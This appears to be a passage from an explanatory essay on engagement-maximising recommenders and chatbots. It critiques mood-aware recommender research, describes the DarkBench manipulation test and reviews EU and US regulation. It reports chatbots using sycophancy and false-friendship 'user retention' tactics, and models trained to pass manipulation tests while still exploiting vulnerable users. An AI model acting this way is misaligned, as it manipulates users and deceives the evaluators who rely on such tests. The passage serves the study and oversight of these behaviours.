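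Some engineers have focused on the worst-affected users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content. A more direct test would use people's own feedback to guide a feed for months. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, announced a study of this kind with Meta, in which Facebook would change how it ranked volunteers' feeds.

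### Recommenders that respond to mood

Some researchers want a recommender to respond to mood directly. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that normally ranks videos by predicted engagement. If a user seems to have been in a negative state for about three days, the system switches to reinforcement learning with a reward that also favours recovery. Jain and colleagues report that moods recovered better and varied less, while engagement remained strong.

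All of this happened in a simulation with 1,000 invented users and 1,000 invented videos over 30 days. The users had no moods separate from their behaviour. Jain and colleagues sorted each day's activity into clusters and gave each cluster a label:

| Behaviour | Label |
|---|---|
| Frequent interaction and steady viewing | Happy |
| A burst of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive use and little engagement | Disappointed |
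| A lot of scrolling but little watching | Stressed |
| No activity | Churned (has left) |

An additional rule marks a user as stressed if their engagement drops sharply.

With these labels, a recommender can improve "mood" by increasing engagement, so it is no surprise that the two rose together. A teenager who watches videos until 3am would count as happy, while someone who cuts back to spend more time with friends might count as stressed and receive videos meant to help them "recover". The experiment therefore can't test whether a platform could improve wellbeing without losing much engagement. A test would need real users to report their moods separately from what they do in the app.

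Even if an app measured mood accurately, a penalty for low-mood days would have to be large enough to change what the app shows. In the two-mood example with g = 20, the mood-lowering content adds 5 minutes of use a day and raises the share of low-mood days by 0.5. The penalty for each low-mood day would therefore have to be equivalent to more than 10 minutes of use to remove the app's incentive to show that content. If the app detected only 60% of low-mood days and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary ones, the measured share of low-mood days would rise by only 0.2, and the penalty would have to exceed 25 minutes. Like the penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested, it would work only if the company was willing to give up some engagement.

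Measuring mood also creates a risk. A recommender that receives mood reports can learn which people use the app more when they are sad, and what keeps them there. If the company later reduced the penalty to meet a growth target, the system would still use that information to rank content, but with less weight on users' wellbeing. A safer design would use mood reports to evaluate experiments but would not give them to the ranking system.

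### Testing chatbots and stating better aims

Developers can also score chatbots for manipulation before releasing them. They could use the farewell test by De Freitas and colleagues, or DarkBench, a broader test that Kran and colleagues published in 2025. DarkBench puts 660 prompts to a chatbot, and other language models check the replies for six types of behaviour, including sycophancy and "user retention" (trying to build a false sense of friendship with the user). Across 14 models, the behaviour being tested appeared in 48% of conversations. Sycophancy was the rarest type, at 13%.

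Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the figures don't show how common they are in ordinary conversations. Companies have since replaced the models. The test's main limitation here is that it covers short exchanges, whereas dependence may develop over weeks of replies that each seem harmless. A developer could also train a model to pass the test without changing how it treats the few users who are easiest to manipulate. Standard sycophancy tests missed this group in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

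Some developers now say they don't aim to maximise engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came to do, though it also tracks whether they return. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user is, and that people shouldn't return to it out of compulsion.

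These aims are sensible, but we can't tell from them which version a company will choose when it compares several. If a warmer chatbot brought back 2% more users but left them slightly lonelier, a company could release it and still sincerely say that people found it useful. Such claims would be easier to check if companies published the measures they use to approve each release.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

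The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Moehring and colleagues say that such feeds are often hard to find and that few people use them. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

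In 2026, the European Commission applied the law to what it calls addictive design. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that the term has no precise definition. She applies it to a service as a whole when its features, data and algorithms work together to keep people using it. The main cases up to December 2026 were:

- **TikTok, February.** The Commission's preliminary view was that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
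- **Shein, February.** The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.
- **Facebook and Instagram, July.** Preliminary findings named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta disputes them, and the case was still open in late November, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.
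- **TikTok, November.** The Commission found, again provisionally, that the "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

The November case most closely matches the worry about engagement metrics. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more people interact with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm them if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This resembles the mechanism Firullo proposed, in which a system that predicts the next response reinforces an existing weakness. This can happen even if the system hasn't learned that sad people use the app more.

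Dawn.fi's *EU* (2026), a Finnish news report, says the European Commission objects that lingering on a TikTok video can override a user's choice of "not interested". It wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on watch time and to rely more on users' explicit choices. This would change what the system optimises, whereas Meta's settlement with American states mostly limits how long teenagers can use its apps.

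Explicit choices have weaknesses too. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users adjust the controls that affect ranking, apart from following accounts. Some people also report or block posts strategically, so that others see less of those posts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Instagram users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If TikTok relied on explicit choices, it would have to prompt people for them or choose a better default for those who don't choose.

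The EU's AI Act has also banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the system significantly impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. It isn't clear whether loneliness would count as such a vulnerability.

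The ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the "objective" or the "effect" of the techniques, which suggests that it can cover unintended results, but the word "purposefully" suggests that it can't. The Commission's non-binding guidelines favour the broader reading. Under them, a system can be covered even if nobody meant it to manipulate people, for instance because it learned to do so from human feedback. Emergent manipulation could therefore be illegal, but a regulator would still have to prove significant harm, and keeping someone talking to a chatbot for another minute would be unlikely to qualify.

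Moehring and colleagues describe a 2024 law in the US state of Minnesota that requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. These disclosures could show outsiders when a platform knew that a change had hurt people.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement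 before passing the bill.
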